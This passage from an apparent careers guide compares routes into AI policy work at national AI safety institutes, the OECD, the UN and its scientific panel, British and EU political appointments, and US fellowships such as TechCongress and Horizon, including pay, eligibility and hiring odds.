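Canada has two separate routes. The institute hires public servants through federal recruitment, which gives preference to citizens and permanent residents, and some posts require both English and French. Academics can take part without joining the government by working on a CIFAR-funded university project. The second route would usually be easier for foreign doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, because Canadian universities recruit internationally.

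Singapore is the most accessible of the four for a foreign researcher who speaks only English. A university can hire on scientific merit, though a foreign recruit still needs a work pass. The institute's research tends to be technical, so a policy generalist would do better to look at the government agency responsible for digital policy.

In Japan and South Korea, language is likely to exclude more people than nationality. The institutes are hosted by public research or technology bodies, which can generally employ foreigners more freely than ministries can. But staff have to read national guidelines, talk to domestic companies and brief officials, which few people can do without fluent Japanese or Korean. A technical visitor might manage in English for a few months on a joint project. Someone who speaks both English and the local language well would be unusually useful, because the institutes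 also test models and compare methods with their counterparts abroad.

Headcounts are a poor way to compare these institutes, because one may include academics who work there one day a week or company employees on one-year secondments, while another counts only its own staff. Applicants will learn more by asking how many people work there full-time, who employs them and how many are due to return to another organisation within a year.

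### Who should look beyond London and Brussels

The Indian machine learning researcher has the most to gain in Singapore. She could use her doctorate there without waiting years for British security clearance or needing an EU passport. A Canadian university project would be her next best option. Neither would give her AISI's early access to unreleased models, so she might still prefer London if AISI starts hiring again.

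The British policy graduate has an unexpected opportunity in Ireland. British citizens can live and work there without a permit, and Irish public bodies generally accept them, so she could help enforce the AI Act in Dublin even though the AI Office in Brussels can't hire her. She doesn't yet have the three years' experience required for the senior inspector's job, but she would start to gain it in a junior post at the Data Protection Commission or in a company's compliance department.

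Small regulators, like small charities, suit people who can already work with little supervision. Before accepting such a post, a candidate should ask how much of an ordinary week they will spend on AI.

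## Entering the OECD, the UN and the Global Partnership on AI

International organisations have small AI teams and few permanent posts for beginners. People often start there as interns, consultants or officials on loan, or as unpaid advisers while employed elsewhere. A candidate's nationality, age and savings therefore matter more here than in London or Brussels.

### Who does the work

The OECD's AI analysts work in Paris, in its Science, Technology and Innovation Directorate. They compare national policies, write reports and prepare meetings of government officials. They also maintain the OECD's catalogue of AI policies with help from governments. The OECD's *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is a typical entry. An official serving as a government's national contact point with the OECD added it on 13 May, and an OECD analyst updated it four days later. An official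 who regularly adds entries can get to know the analysts long before applying for a job.

Groups of outside experts from universities, companies, charities and governments advise the analysts on subjects such as AI incidents. The Global Partnership on AI used to run its own expert groups, but it combined its work with the OECD's in July 2024. The OECD provides the partnership's secretariat, so people who want a staff job there can look for OECD vacancies. Research centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo have also supported the partnership's projects, and they hire their own staff.

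The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, in New York, works for the Secretary-General. Its July 2026 announcements, in the UN's *News and Resources*, included the scientific panel's preliminary report and an agreement to help African countries build digital infrastructure and AI skills. Someone who joins the office may spend more time on poorer countries' access to AI than on dangerous models.

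The same office coordinates the secretariat of the scientific panel, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The secretariat also involves staff from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards. It organises meetings and helps with content when the panel asks, but it doesn't direct the science. This work suits a good organiser or editor better than someone who wants to run experiments.

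UNESCO and the ITU have their own AI programmes. UNESCO helps governments apply the recommendation on AI ethics that its members adopted in 2021. The ITU, in Geneva, runs a large annual AI summit and publishes reports such as *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Both agencies hire separately from the UN Secretariat, so candidates need to check their careers pages too.

It is hard to say how many people do this work. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Personnel Statistics* (2025) gives staff numbers by organisation and duty station but doesn't count AI specialists separately. The best clue to the size of the New York office is its first budget. The Secretary-General asked for $8.5 million for 2025 to start carrying out the Pact for the Future, a 2024 agreement that covers AI among many other subjects. The request included creating the office. Member states approved $2.9 million and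 seven new posts, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. The office also inherited staff from its predecessor, the technology envoy's team, so its total is higher than seven.

### Junior programmes at the OECD

The Young Associates Programme, for people with only a bachelor's degree, lasts two years and pays €3,886 a month, free of French income tax. According to Impactpool, associates also receive about €21,000 when they leave, in place of pension contributions. That could cover much of the cost of a master's degree.

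The OECD intends its associates to go on to a master's or doctorate. In an earlier round, it described the programme as preparation for postgraduate study and required applicants to explain how they would use the experience to pursue one of these degrees. An associate who hopes to stay in Paris would normally have to leave, finish the degree and compete again.

The OECD's 2026–2028 young associate round had only 11 places across the whole organisation, from trade to farming, according to a notice from Turkey's higher education council (YÖK, *OECD Young Associates Programme*, 2025). The post closest to AI policy was in the data governance and privacy division (OECD, *Young Associate 2026-28*), so someone interested only in AI was competing for a single place.

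Applications for that round opened in mid-November 2025 and closed a month later. Applicants took an online aptitude test in December, then did video interviews and written assessments in January and February. Offers went out in March and April for a September start.

The British policy graduate from the earlier examples should check the OECD's website now, because the next deadline for the Young Associates Programme may be 20 December 2026. That date comes from *The Young Associates Programme (YAP)*, a calendar entry from GVSU, an American university. The last round accepted people who finished their degrees between January 2025 and September 2026. If the OECD makes those dates a year later for the next round, she will still qualify.

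The OECD's internships offer many more places, about 500 a year as of 2019. They are for students, normally last up to six months at first and come with a modest allowance. Managers recruit throughout the year and can take up to three months to choose someone, according to OECD (2025). An applicant who hears nothing for six months can update the form and apply again. Each team looks for what it needs at the time, so a student who wants AI work should name relevant subjects and skills in the application rather than describe a general interest in public policy.

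The OECD has also run a Young Professionals Program, which offered well-paid jobs in Paris to people further into their careers. In 2015 it attracted about 7,000 applications for 19 places, or 368 for each, according to Devex's *OECD Young Professionals Program*. That figure is too old to predict today's odds.

Most people join the OECD later in their careers. When it launched the Young Associates Programme, the OECD said that it had traditionally hired mid-career professionals for policy analysis and that the average age in its entry-level grade was 31.5. Someone rejected at 24 therefore has plenty of time to work elsewhere and apply again.

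### The UN's examination

The UN Young Professionals Programme can lead to a permanent career, but few AI specialists will find a suitable exam round. Candidates must be no older than 32 and come from a country with too few nationals on the UN's staff. The UN chooses the exam subjects each year according to its needs. The 2025 round was for communication specialists. The nearest recent match for a technical candidate was the 2023 exam, which included information systems and technology.

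Applicants need at least a first degree, but that may not be enough to reach the exam. If more than 40 eligible people from one country apply in the same subject, the UN ranks them by education, knowledge of its official languages and work experience. A graduate from a large country can therefore lose a place in the exam to people with master's degrees. Those who get through take a general paper and a specialised one, followed by a video interview with a panel.

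The UN puts successful candidates on a roster for three years, but this doesn't guarantee them a job. According to the UN's 2023 brochure, applications opened in April and results came out between March and May of the following year. Someone could therefore pass after about a year, wait three more and still receive no offer. The UN's *Overview of human resources management reform* (2014) was already responding to a request from member states to speed up placement.

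Candidates who get an offer have better prospects than those on most junior routes. They start on a two-year contract at the P-1 or P-2 grade and may then receive a continuing contract, which has no end date. The UN can send them to any of its offices, so a recruit who wanted to work on AI in New York might start on something else in Nairobi.

According to OpenIGO, a careers website, there are about 50,000 applications and 100 successful candidates a year, or about 500 applications for each successful candidate. The website gives no source for these figures.

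The exam matters even to people who can't sit it, because a UN staffing instruction reserves almost all P-1 and P-2 posts in the Secretariat's regular budget for the programme. Donors usually fund the junior posts that outsiders see advertised. The P-2 vacancy in the digital technologies office was probably one of these, because it required experience with trust funds.

### Junior Professional Officers

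A Junior Professional Officer (JPO) works for an international organisation and is paid for by a government, usually their own. Candidates compete mainly with people from their own country, so their odds can be much better than in a worldwide competition. But people whose governments fund no suitable posts can't use this route. Sponsoring governments often set an age limit in the early thirties.

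Germany advertised one such post in the OECD's *Junior Professional Officer Programme (JPO)* for 2026, a two-year position in the Secretary-General's office with a possible third year. Applicants needed a master's degree and at least two years of relevant work after their first degree. The officer would prepare briefings and speeches and report directly to the chief of staff and the deputy, so a fairly junior person would see how decisions reach the top of the organisation.

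This post would have suited the German lawyer from the earlier examples better than the UN one in New York. The OECD accepted law degrees and experience in a private company, although he would have needed some French. AI would have been only a small part of the job, but afterwards he could have applied to the OECD's AI team with two years of policy experience.

Staying on depends mainly on money. Even the third year depended on the OECD's priorities, the available funds and the officer's performance. When the sponsor stops paying, the organisation has to fund a post from its own budget or let the officer go, however good their work is. A candidate can ask the sponsoring government how many of its last ten officers stayed in the system, and for how long.

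| Route | Main limits | Pay | Length | Applicants per place | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Young Associate | Recent bachelor's, no postgraduate enrolment | €3,886 a month | Two years | Unknown, with 11 places in 2026 | Low, as associates are meant to return to study |
| OECD internship | Students | Modest allowance | Usually up to six months at first | Unknown, with about 500 interns in 2019 | No commitment |
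| UN Young Professionals | Aged 32 or under, from a listed country | P-1 or P-2 salary | Two years at first | About 500, on an unsourced estimate | Good once hired |
| Junior Professional Officer | Sponsor's nationality and age rules, often two years' experience | Junior professional salary, paid by the sponsor | Two or three years | Unknown | Depends on the budget |
| Consultancy | Expertise in the task | Daily or fixed fee | Weeks to months | Varies | No right to a post |
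| UN scientific panel | Outstanding expertise | A part-time role, not a salaried post | Three years | 65 | Not a job |

### Why consultants and advisers get in first

A manager at the UN can't create a job on their own, because member states approve the regular budget and the posts in it. Hiring a consultant is much easier. If a team needs a paper on how countries report AI incidents, it can use project money to pay someone for three months. By the end, the consultant knows the staff, has learned how the organisation edits a text and has a relevant publication. This makes their application for the next vacancy much stronger, though it doesn't entitle them to the job.

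A small UN office can rely heavily on temporary help. One example is the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN organisations are run, though it doesn't work on AI. Of the 36 people who worked in its secretariat in 2025, 15 were on short-term routes: 11 interns, two consultants and two JPOs, who were among its 23 staff. The interns may not all have been there at once.

Consultants bear the financial risk. Someone who charges $300 a day and finds 120 days of work in a year earns $36,000, from which they may have to pay tax, health insurance and pension contributions, and they have no income between contracts. The UN Secretariat normally limits consultants to 24 months' work in any three years. A person with savings or a working partner can live like this for a while, but a parent in Geneva who is the family's only earner probably can't. Foreigners on a work visa, such as the Indian machine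 learning researcher once an employer sponsors her, should check whether the visa allows freelance work.

The UN Secretariat poses a similar problem because it has traditionally not paid its interns. Living in New York for six months costs far more than most graduates can save.

Expert groups usually expect members to have an income already. A professor can attend meetings and comment on drafts during a normal working week, and a company may pay an employee to do the same, but a freelancer gives up paid work for every meeting. Governments and the organisation's own staff usually propose the members, so people outside well-known institutions may never hear about a place. If a member can afford to take part, the organisation's analysts can see how that person thinks and writes before a job or consultancy comes up.

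The UN's scientific panel advertised its seats openly. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for 40 places, so about one in 65 succeeded. The panel sought outstanding experts and allowed no more than two members from any country, so the better odds than in the UN's junior exam don't mean a seat was easier to get. Terms last three years, according to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, so most seats shouldn't open again until 2029.

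A junior researcher has a better chance of contributing through a panel member. The panel can form working groups and consult outside experts informally, and its members have other jobs. A doctoral student who works with a member might help review the evidence for a chapter. The student should agree beforehand whether they will be credited, since uncredited work is hard to show to an employer.

Officials can avoid most of the financial risk through a secondment, because their own employer usually keeps paying them. GovAI also lends staff to the OECD, and Talos has placed fellows with the OECD's AI team. UN agencies also second staff to one another. The ITU and UNESCO supply members of the panel's secretariat, so someone in an ordinary policy job at either could come to work for the panel.

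There doesn't seem to be any public data on how many OECD or UN staff began as consultants or expert advisers. The average age at the OECD's entry grade is 31.5, which shows that most recruits had jobs before joining, but not where they worked.

### The International AI Safety Report and Geneva's Simon Institute

Work on the International AI Safety Report is good preparation for supporting the UN panel, because both summarise existing research without recommending policies. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, now co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The report's writers spend months judging how strongly the evidence supports a claim, such as whether three studies justify the word "likely", and this is the main skill the panel needs from its support staff.

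Applicants have a better chance of joining the writing team or the secretariat at AISI than the report's advisory panel, which consists of nominees, many of them already senior. On the UK government's list of members, for instance, the British representative was a department's chief scientific adviser, and the UN's was Amandeep Gill, the under-secretary-general who leads its digital technologies office. Reviewing a draft is a more realistic start for an outside researcher, though it pays little or nothing.

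The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, studies how international institutions can deal with advanced AI and works with diplomats on the subject. Small countries may have only a few diplomats in Geneva, who have to follow health, trade and human rights as well as AI. Think tank staff learn to explain a technical problem to these diplomats in ten minutes, and they see which phrases governments will and won't accept.

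The institute has few jobs, and British or Indian recruits would need a Swiss work permit. The UN's dialogue on AI governance is also due to move, with its first full session scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Location matters more for jobs that depend on meeting diplomats in person than for research jobs.

### How the budget cuts affected hiring

In October 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed abolishing 2,681 Secretariat posts, 18.8 per cent of the total, which would leave 11,594 (Xinhua, *UN chief proposes 18.8 pct UN staff reduction for 2026*, 2025). More than half of the posts to be cut were already vacant (IPS, *UN Restructuring May Result in Over 2,600 Staff Reductions in the Secretariat*, 2025). Abolishing a vacant post still removes a job that an outsider might have got, so counting only redundancies understates what applicants lost from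 the cuts.

The final figure was slightly higher. On the last day of 2025, a speaker in the UN's budget committee said that the UN would cut 2,900 positions the next morning and that over 1,000 people had signed agreements to leave. Other staff who lost their posts may still be looking for work inside the UN, and its rules generally give them some preference for suitable vacancies. Outsiders who apply for AI policy posts may now be competing with experienced UN officials who lost theirs.

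The workforce of the whole UN system, not just the Secretariat, shrank by about 12 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management* (2026), a summary from FICSA, a federation of staff associations. UN finance officials expected total revenue to fall by about 21 per cent between 2024 and 2027. The largest reductions were in humanitarian aid and peace operations, so AI teams may have been cut less than average. The United States, which supplied about 8 per cent of UNESCO's budget, also announced in 2025 that it would leave that agency at the end of 2026.

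The UN got some financial relief in mid-2026, when member states agreed that it need not credit them for unspent money it had never received. But the UN's controller said that cash for the regular budget would still run out after August unless more countries paid, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The United States was on course to owe about $1.8 billion by the end of the year. A few days later, an official in Geneva said that no more layoffs were planned for the time being, according to Swissinfo's *Pressure eased on UN layoffs, official says in Geneva* (2026).

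The outlook for 2027 is only a little better. In September a State Department spokesman told IANS that Washington had identified 4,000 UN positions that could be cut (*US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts*, 2026). Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reported in October that Guterres had proposed a budget of $3.3 billion, 1.2 per cent below this year's. His proposal would still abolish some posts and downgrade others.

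Hiring has also become slower. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, took an average of 226 days to recruit an international professional, against a benchmark of 120, partly because it paused hiring to save money, according to a WFP audit (2025). The WFP isn't an AI employer, but the Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of Staff Recruitment Policies and Practices* (2026) found long timelines and bureaucratic bottlenecks across the 28 organisations it covered. An applicant for a UN post can expect to wait at least four months, and possibly much longer.

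The UN's cuts don't directly reduce hiring at the OECD, which has a separate budget, but they probably increase the number of experienced people applying there.

### Whether the proposed monitoring body would create jobs

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asking UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" for the most advanced AI. The institution would set standards, make it possible to verify that developers follow them, and call governments together when models pass certain capability levels. The proposal contains no budget, headquarters, staffing plan or date.

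Support has grown since then. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters on 22 September. Three days later, Perspektif's Turkish-language report *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the number of countries at 26. Neither the United States nor China had joined. Without them, the institution could still publish standards and hire analysts, but it would struggle to inspect the companies that build most of the leading models.

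The UN's scientific panel is a useful comparison because it was far less controversial. A UN advisory body recommended it in 2024, member states agreed on its terms in August 2025, and its members took their seats in February 2026. The panel has no powers over companies and borrows much of its secretariat, yet setting it up took about a year and a half. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections, opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

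This institution does not exist yet, so it is a poor basis for planning a career move in 2027. If governments create it, they will probably start with a small team of diplomats and officials on loan, then recruit technical inspectors once they have agreed what to inspect. Until then, the work on it is in the foreign and digital ministries of the countries that signed, where staff have to draft the mandate and estimate how many inspectors it would need.

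## Choosing between political appointment and the career civil service

Ministers get expert advice from career officials and from political advisers they choose themselves. An official who understands AI usually sends a paper to the minister through several managers, any of whom may change it. A political adviser can read the final version, discuss it with the minister alone and point out which option will anger the party's MPs. Advisers accept much less job security in return for this access.

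### Special advisers in London

A British minister can choose a special adviser without advertising the job, though the prime minister has to approve the choice. Many advisers have already worked for the party, an MP or a sympathetic think tank, because ministers want people they can trust with political secrets.

There were 159 special advisers on 31 March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026). *Spad numbers rocket to all-time high under Starmer* (Dunton, 2026) reported that this was a record and 22 per cent more than a year earlier. About a third worked for the prime minister. The science secretary had five, who covered everything from AI to space, so a candidate who wants to advise only on AI will rarely find an opening.

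Junior special advisers earn £47,525 to £57,459, and the next band runs from £64,850 to £91,067. The most senior can earn £160,000, slightly more than AISI's usual ceiling for technical staff. But special advisers can't use statutory powers or manage public money or civil servants, as the Institute for Government explains. Their influence depends on the minister listening to them.

An adviser's job ends when the minister's does, or straight after a general election if that comes sooner. This rule ended the appointments of all of Keir Starmer's own advisers when Andy Burnham replaced him as prime minister in summer 2026, although Burnham's ministers could reappoint them. Departing advisers get severance pay, which they must repay if a minister reappoints them. These payments cost £3.1 million in 2024–25, when the government changed, and £0.2 million the following year.

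### Commissioners' cabinets and parliamentary assistants

A European Commissioner chooses most of their cabinet, within limits on its size. Recent Commissions have also required each cabinet to include several nationalities and a share of existing Commission staff. Cabinet members brief the Commissioner, pass instructions to officials and settle disputes with other cabinets before the Commissioners meet. One member may handle the AI Act for the whole cabinet and can therefore influence decisions that dozens of AI Office staff then carry out.

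Outsiders usually join a Commissioner's cabinet as temporary agents. They are paid on the EU's normal salary scale, and their contracts end no later than the Commissioner's term. Permanent officials keep their status and return to a department afterwards, so a cabinet job is much less risky for someone who has already passed an EU competition.

It is easier for a beginner to become an assistant to a member of the European Parliament (MEP). The MEP picks the assistant, and Parliament pays the salary from an allowance of about €30,000 a month that covers all the MEP's staff. Assistants normally need EU citizenship. Their contracts last no longer than the parliamentary term and end early if the MEP leaves. An MEP who loses trust in an assistant can also ask Parliament to end the contract.

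When a think tank sends an amendment to an MEP's office, an assistant is often the first person to read it. If the member is leading Parliament's work on a law, the assistant may also draft compromises and attend negotiations. Applicants should check which committees the member sits on, because an assistant to a fisheries specialist will do little work on the AI Act.

| Job | Who chooses | Pay | Speed of hiring | When the job ends |
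|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK special adviser | Minister, with the prime minister's approval | £47,525–£160,000 | Can be days | When the minister leaves office, or after an election |
| Commission cabinet member | Commissioner | EU salary scale | Can be weeks | With the Commissioner's term at the latest, though officials return to a department |
| MEP's assistant | MEP | Set within the member's staff allowance | Can be weeks | At the end of the term, or earlier if the member leaves or loses trust |
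| Permanent official | Selection panel, on merit | Published grade | Usually months | No fixed end |

### What the prime ministers' AI advisers actually were

Britain has had three prime ministerial AI advisers since 2023, and probably none of them held that post as a special adviser. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was a direct ministerial appointee. Ministers make these appointments for short, specific tasks, usually without a competition, according to the government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026). Appointees aren't employees or civil servants, and they normally work unpaid. They can advise the government but can't take decisions for it. An appointment usually lasts less than 18 months and can be extended by up to 18 more, though the minister can end it at any time.

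| Person and post | Formal status | Time commitment | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry de Zoete, prime minister's AI adviser | Civil servant | Not published | 2023 to July 2024 |
| Matt Clifford, prime minister's AI opportunities adviser | Direct ministerial appointee, unpaid | One day a week | January to July 2025 |
| Jade Leung, prime minister's AI adviser | Probably a civil servant | Split with her job at AISI | August 2025 to September 2026 |
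| Ian Hogarth, chair of the taskforce and then AISI | Direct ministerial appointee, at least in 2025 | 10 days a year in 2025 | June 2023 to December 2025 |
| Henry de Zoete, director of AISI | Probably a civil servant | Not published | Since August 2026 |

Clifford had good access despite working only one day a week. A minister told Parliament that Clifford would report directly to the prime minister and the science secretary, and bring together a team from both their offices (Clark, 2025, *Matt Clifford*).

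Leung had the same two bosses, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, but her formal status is less clear. She isn't on the Cabinet Office's March 2026 list of special advisers or the list of direct appointees that a science minister gave Parliament (Murray, 2025, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). If she was a civil servant, that would explain how she could advise Burnham after Starmer's special advisers lost their posts. When she stepped down, the Cabinet Office promised to name a new adviser in due course.

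Hogarth stayed a partner at Plural, an investment firm, while he chaired the taskforce and then AISI. By 2025 his commitment was 10 days a year, which is too little time to manage the institute day to day. He could advise its leaders and introduce them to people in the industry, while officials managed the budget and staff.

De Zoete began in a purely political job as special adviser to the education secretary, Michael Gove, from 2010 to 2013. He later worked for the campaign to leave the EU, co-founded and sold a company that switched people's energy suppliers, and joined the Cabinet Office's board. In 2023 he became Rishi Sunak's AI adviser. Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that both that role and the part-time job de Zoete took under Labour in March 2026 were civil service posts. He became AISI's director five months later.

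De Zoete took 16 years to get from special adviser to director, with a business career in between, so a young adviser can't easily plan to take the same route. But his career should reassure people who worry that working for one party will shut them out when the other wins.

### The case for appointees and the case against

Speed is the easiest advantage to measure. Clifford became lead reviewer of the government's AI action plan on 22 July 2024, less than three weeks after the general election, and finished in that role six weeks later, according to *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025). Suzanne Ashman, by contrast, was recruited to a civil service post as managing partner of Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs British AI companies. The unit's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) describes a three-month competition with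 five stages and more than 60 candidates. Ministers, who had no part in the competition, could be surer that Ashman was the best available candidate, but a new government that wanted a plan by the autumn might not have waited that long. Under government guidance, however, ministers should not use direct appointments merely to save time.

Ministers also get someone they trust who knows the industry. Clifford and Hogarth had both invested in technology companies, and few career officials know as many founders. It is harder to tell how much the government gained, because nobody can say how far any one of the people involved would have got without the others. De Zoete's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, credits him with leading the work to set up AISI and the Bletchley summit. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* credits Clifford with much of the same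 work. Hogarth chaired the taskforce, and career officials such as Nate Burnikell worked on it from the start.

The government can lose this knowledge when the party in power changes. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, de Zoete's term in Downing Street ended in July 2024, the month Labour won the election. He didn't return to a government AI post for 20 months. But Clifford worked for both Sunak and Starmer, so people without close party ties may be able to stay on through a change that would end a special adviser's appointment.

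Parliament and the public also find it harder to check how ministers chose an appointee. According to Thomas-Symonds (2025, *Ministers*), the rules on direct appointments were in an internal note until October 2025. The published guidance that replaced it expanded the checks on conflicts of interest and requires departments to announce appointments. Departments still have to keep their records up to date. In December 2025, Murray's list showed Clifford's advisory post as "live", although Clifford had left at the end of July, according to Markson (2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*).

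Civil service status doesn't guarantee openness either. The science department told Trendall that de Zoete's March appointment had followed the rules, but wouldn't say whether it had advertised the job or considered anyone else.

Critics worry most about ties to companies. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that Clifford had financial interests in almost 500 technology firms, and that his public register had left out several AI businesses. He had agreed with the government not to make new investments in AI companies while he was an adviser, and to stay out of investment decisions at his firm, Entrepreneur First, for ten weeks afterwards.

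Hogarth accepted stricter terms. He sold his shares in Anthropic and two other AI companies at their June 2023 value, according to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), so he couldn't profit from anything that happened after he became chair. Selling shares removes a financial interest more reliably than a promise of recusal, though it may deter some of the people ministers most want. Conflicts of interest also depend on the person's investments rather than the type of post. De Zoete, for example, has invested in more than a hundred start-ups and has been a civil servant for most of his time in AI policy.

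### Clifford's move to Anthropic

By 2026 Clifford was no longer the prime minister's adviser, but he still chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September Anthropic announced that he would lead its work with governments outside North America. He planned to keep the ARIA job.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest", because much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked how the government would stop Anthropic from benefiting from ARIA's commercially valuable information. ARIA, a public agency, also had a commercial licence with Anthropic, so its chair would be working for one of its suppliers.

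Other critics objected to the Anthropic job itself. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position in later disputes. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, complained that British start-ups would now have to compete against a well-connected man who was supposed to champion them.

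According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, Clifford said he was joining the company because no single actor should make the decisions that determine AI's effects, and because he believed Anthropic took seriously people's wish for a say in those decisions. Anthropic said he had played no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with it and had no access to them. Nobody has accused him of acting improperly.

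The government had also reviewed the arrangement in advance. The science minister told Onwurah that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Under these safeguards, he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and wouldn't use ARIA's information to help the company.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, four days after the announcement. He said he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that MPs had forced him out. He agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. Onwurah said the decision was right but that questions remained (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

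The criticism of the overlap is stronger than the criticism of the move. More than a year had passed since Clifford left Downing Street, which is a long time in AI policy, and his published conditions did not require him to wait before joining an AI company. But as ARIA's chair, he would have kept learning about researchers' and companies' plans. Even if he left the room when Anthropic came up, he would have known what its competitors were working on.

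The safeguards disadvantaged ARIA too, because it couldn't agree any partnership with Anthropic during the last two months, even one that would have helped its research. McDonald expressed confidence in these measures but also asked officials to look at stronger rules.

### Whether career officials preserve expertise

Career officials can stay when a government falls, so in principle they remember what earlier ministers tried and why it failed. This only works if they also stay on the same subject, and many don't. In 2019 the Institute for Government estimated that excessive turnover was costing the civil service up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. Officials often had to change jobs to get a pay rise or promotion. Figures for people leaving a department also leave out those who move to another team inside it, although their old team loses just as much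 knowledge.

Even if only one in five members of an AI policy team left each year, about half of the original team would be gone after three years. A minister who arrived in the fourth year might find that nobody in the room had worked on the previous bill.

The record on turnover in British AI policy is mixed. Three people have served as the prime minister's AI adviser since 2023, none for much more than a year. AISI has also had three directors, two of them from career posts. But Burnikell has stayed throughout, and Oliver Ilott left AISI for other senior AI posts, so the government kept his knowledge.

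Reorganisations can disrupt the career civil service as well. The department that approved Clifford's safeguards was only weeks old, and its top official was an interim permanent secretary.

A permanent contract preserves expertise only if the official can afford to stay. Candidates who want to specialise can ask how long the last three people in the job stayed and whether promotion is possible without leaving AI policy.

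### Choosing by time and risk

Someone who takes a political job in January 2027 can count on less than three years in it. Voters will elect a new European Parliament in June 2029, the Commission's term ends later that year, and the UK must hold a general election by August 2029. The job could end much sooner if their minister resigns.

That may be long enough for someone who wants to influence one particular law and has savings to cover a few months without work. While he waits for the AI Office's next call, the German lawyer could work as an assistant to an MEP on digital policy and learn how Parliament negotiates. The British policy graduate can't normally take that job without an EU passport. She could work for an MP in Westminster, which might lead to a special adviser post if the MP became a minister, but she shouldn't rely on it.

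Direct appointments mainly suit people who already have a reputation and another income. A founder or investor should ask which shares they would have to sell and at what price, and which jobs they could take after the appointment ends. They should also expect journalists to examine these arrangements.

A career post is usually the better choice for someone planning ten or more years ahead, particularly if they have a family to support. In Brussels, a permanent official can spend a few years in a cabinet and then return to a department. British officials can get similar access by working in a minister's private office, the small team of civil servants that handles the minister's papers and meetings. Private office staff see most of the advice that reaches the minister, including the special advisers' comments, and they keep their jobs when the minister leaves.

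## How the routes compare with those into Washington

In Washington, charities and scientific societies pay outsiders to work inside Congress and federal agencies, often for a year. American politicians also fill thousands of posts that would go to career officials in London or Brussels. An engineer who has never worked in government can therefore get a job there more easily than in Europe, but the job may change or disappear after an election.

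### The three main fellowships

TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress and congressional committees. Applicants for January 2027 had until 25 June 2026 to send two essays, a policy memo and a CV without their name on it. Selection takes eight to ten weeks, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, and includes interviews of 20 and 45 minutes. Fellows spend their first three weeks learning how Congress works and the next three finding an office to join. TechCongress arranges meetings for them and reports that every fellow so far has found a placement.

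The early-career track of the TechCongress fellowship is for people with two to six years' experience, including postgraduate study. It pays $6,500 a month from January to October, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. Fellows research issues, write legislation and prepare hearings, much as ordinary staff do. They don't need a security clearance, but committees that require one may be reluctant to take fellows without it.

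The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity, places people in federal agencies and think tanks as well as Congress. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for 2027, which set out this timetable:

1. **August to November 2026.** Applicants answered written questions by 30 August, then faced interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.
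2. **January to March 2027.** Fellows train remotely and part-time in how the government works and how to write policy memos, so they can keep their present jobs. The training ends with a weekend in Washington.
3. **April to May.** Fellows choose which hosts to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview preparation.
4. **Summer.** Most fellows start full-time work, and Horizon begins paying them.

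Horizon pays junior fellows at a rate of $78,000 a year, fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years' experience and no doctorate, can work only at think tanks, for six months. Most Talos fellows also go to think tanks. Fellows and senior fellows at Horizon can work in government for a year, with a possible second term.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run its fellowship, which normally requires a doctorate, for more than 50 years. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) lists 148 fellows in the 2025–26 class, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. Many work on subjects such as health or energy, so these numbers greatly overstate the fellowship's contribution to AI policy.

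### Other ways into the federal government

Universities and eligible non-profit organisations can lend staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. A computer science professor might spend two years at an agency while remaining a university employee, and the university and the agency would agree how to split the salary. Extensions can bring the total to four years. This resembles a secondment to the European Commission, except that the lender doesn't have to be a government.

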